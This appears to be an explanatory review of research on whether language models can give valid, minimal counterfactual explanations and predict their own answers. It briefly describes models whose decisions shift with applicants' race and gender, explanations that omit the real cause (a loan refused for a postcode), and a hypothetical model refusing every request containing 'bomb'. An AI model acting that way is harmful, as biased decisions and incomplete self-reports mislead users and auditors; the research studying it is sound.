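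Minimality is harder to check. The edited review replaces three criticisms, and replacing one might have been enough. Finding the smallest edit that works would require searching an enormous number of possible texts. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using descriptions with two to four features. One of their tasks is to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The permitted values give 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and look up the nearest house that got a different answer.

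Distance here is the average change across all features, after dividing each change by that feature's full range. Suppose a model prices a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor below $1.5 million. The nearest house it prices above that amount has 5,000 square feet and is otherwise the same. The table shows three edits the model might propose. The excess distance is how much farther a valid edit goes than necessary.

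| Proposed edit | Distance | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 square feet | 0.013 | No | not applicable |
| 5,000 square feet | 0.053 | Yes | 0 |
| 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors | 0.726 | Yes | 0.673 |

Changing the house's size to 3,500 square feet would mislead the user, while changing it to match the largest house on the list would give a true explanation that the user could have guessed.

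### Edits that go too far or not far enough

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found both kinds of error in all seven models they tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they simply asked o3 for a counterfactual, its edits were always valid but overshot by an average of 16 per cent of the full range for income prediction, 42 per cent for house prices and 50 per cent for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house 46 per cent of the time.

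They then told the models to make the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. The valid edits were now very close to the smallest possible, but far fewer edits were valid. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all models and tasks, the share of edits that matched a nearest counterfactual exactly rose from 2.9 to 14.9 per cent, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

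Unstable answers don't explain these failures, because when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed edits failed under every wording. Difficulty with the arithmetic may have limited the weaker models, but o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 separate trials. The remaining explanation is that the models predicted their own answers poorly. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never explicitly tried to predict its answers, and it often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to make these predictions raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

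The maths results are weaker evidence of this problem. Across seven open models, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that between 0 and 13 per cent of the rewritten maths problems were valid, compared with 42 to 99 per cent of edited film reviews. In one example, a Llama model correctly gave 16 pounds as the weight of a box of sweets, and the researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed an initial 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the rewritten problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. Both errors could come from poor arithmetic rather than a lack of insight into how the model makes decisions.

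### Larger and newer models

On simple tasks, larger models produce valid edits much more often than smaller ones. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models on film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the share of valid edits for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of asking.

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
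|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size came with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer. Telling a model to list the decisive words first and then change only those usually made its edits smaller and closer to the marked passages, but the edits were not consistently more likely to be valid.

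The high figures for film reviews are less impressive than they look, because it is easy to turn a negative review into a positive one, and any competent classifier will label the two differently. A model can therefore pass this test using what it has learned about reviews in general.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked newer models about less obvious changes. In one case, they added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose correct answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. But when they showed each model the edit and asked whether it would change the answer, both answered no.

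Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about code. When asked to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, it used an explicit loop in two of five solutions. The edited task also required variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", after Python's words for writing loops. Opus 4.7 predicted that this would not change whether it used a loop, because it could add the variables without using them. All five of its new solutions used a loop.

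Raw accuracy can hide such failures. If only 5 per cent of edits change a model's answers, the model can score 95 per cent by always predicting "no change". Zeng, Assis and Wang therefore measure how much better a model does than a simple rule like this. The newer models showed some skill by this measure but were far from perfect. Some smaller models were better than several of the strongest ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

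### Explanations that help someone else predict the model

Most explanations that language models give are general reasons, not edits, but researchers can test those with edited inputs too. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a listener will expect it to say that penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets people work out the model's answers to related questions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. This policy is bad, but an auditor who is given an accurate explanation of it can predict exactly where the model will refuse too much or too little.

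Chen and colleagues collected questions related to each explanation and kept those whose answer the explanation implied. They defined precision as

number of questions where the implied answer matches the model's ÷ number of questions kept.

In one failure, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then said that it was not hard to find pork belly there. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, the precision of explanations was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make those explanations more accurate.

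Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because people might have guessed many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other language models predict each answer with and without the explanation, and calculated

(accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the explanation has corrected 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30 per cent. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most tasks, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent.

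This is the best evidence for self-explanation, and it is compatible with the poor results for edits. An explanation based on age and blood pressure can help someone predict many nearby cases without identifying the exact value at which the answer changes. But the gain is an average, and between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

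### Edits written by a second model

The edited input can come from a source other than the model under examination. Earlier methods replaced keywords or used a separate language model to write candidate edits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that tests such edits experimentally. It collects 30 responses from the target model to each of many prompts, and a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour. The second model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses from the target, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

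In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B often gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The function's code called these inputs "max" and "min", though it did not use them as a maximum and minimum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 responses in 30 to 1 in 30. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

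A valid edit shows that the target model answers differently when given the new text, regardless of who wrote the edit. If the target wrote it, its success is also some evidence that the model can predict its own answers. A failed edit from the target means that the user received a false explanation, while one from a second model is only a discarded guess. Zeng, Assis and Wang use a second model to produce training data, returning failed edits to it for revision until one works or they give up. Using a second model seems better for someone who only wants a true counterfactual. Neither approach guarantees the smallest edit, and a second model may never propose the change that matters.

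Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show that running the changed case can be much more reliable than asking a model about it. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Adding this information shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.85, a 47-fold change in the odds. When they asked the model to answer as it would have without knowing race or gender, the average difference from the answers it actually gave without that information grew to 9.24. For the Qwen model, the difference grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

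Removing race and gender from a case and giving it to a fresh copy of the model shows what the model would have decided without that information. When the researchers let the models query such a copy and asked them what they would have decided, GPT-4.1 queried it in 35 per cent of cases and Qwen in 8 per cent.

### Predicting an answer without reporting its cause

Suppose a language model screens loan applications and turns down an applicant mainly because of her postcode. When asked for a counterfactual, it writes that she would have been approved with an income of £60,000, and in a new conversation it does approve the same application with that income. The model has predicted its own behaviour correctly, so the explanation is valid, but it omits that she would also have been approved at her present income if she had lived two streets away.

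A model can also make a correct prediction without any access to how it made the decision. Zeng, Assis and Wang note that it might rely on clues in the prompt or on general knowledge of how language models behave. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model trained to describe its own preferences may retrieve a stored fact about itself without monitoring the process that produces its decisions.

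One test for special access compares a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider with the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Training improved the predictions, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

Other results, however, suggest that models can predict and explain their own behaviour better than other models can. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, though the paper calls the overall evidence mixed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations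 scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers attribute to privileged self-knowledge.

Even if models are better at predicting their own answers, that would not show that they can report what caused those answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, which doesn't require awareness of how they process a question. A model could, in effect, work out its answer to the edited case and report it without explaining why that answer differs from its original one.

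A well-chosen edit can show what contributed to a model's output. The experiment with the random-number function shows that the names "max" and "min" contributed to Gemma's error, but not how they did so inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not internal computation. Testing a claim about the computation requires an independent check, such as intervening on the network's internal features.

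Reading a model's internal features without changing them was not enough even to predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, or to either of two other tools that describe a network's activity in words, did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely included a statement that one caused the other. For one of the tools, a language model that checked the descriptions found such a statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour.
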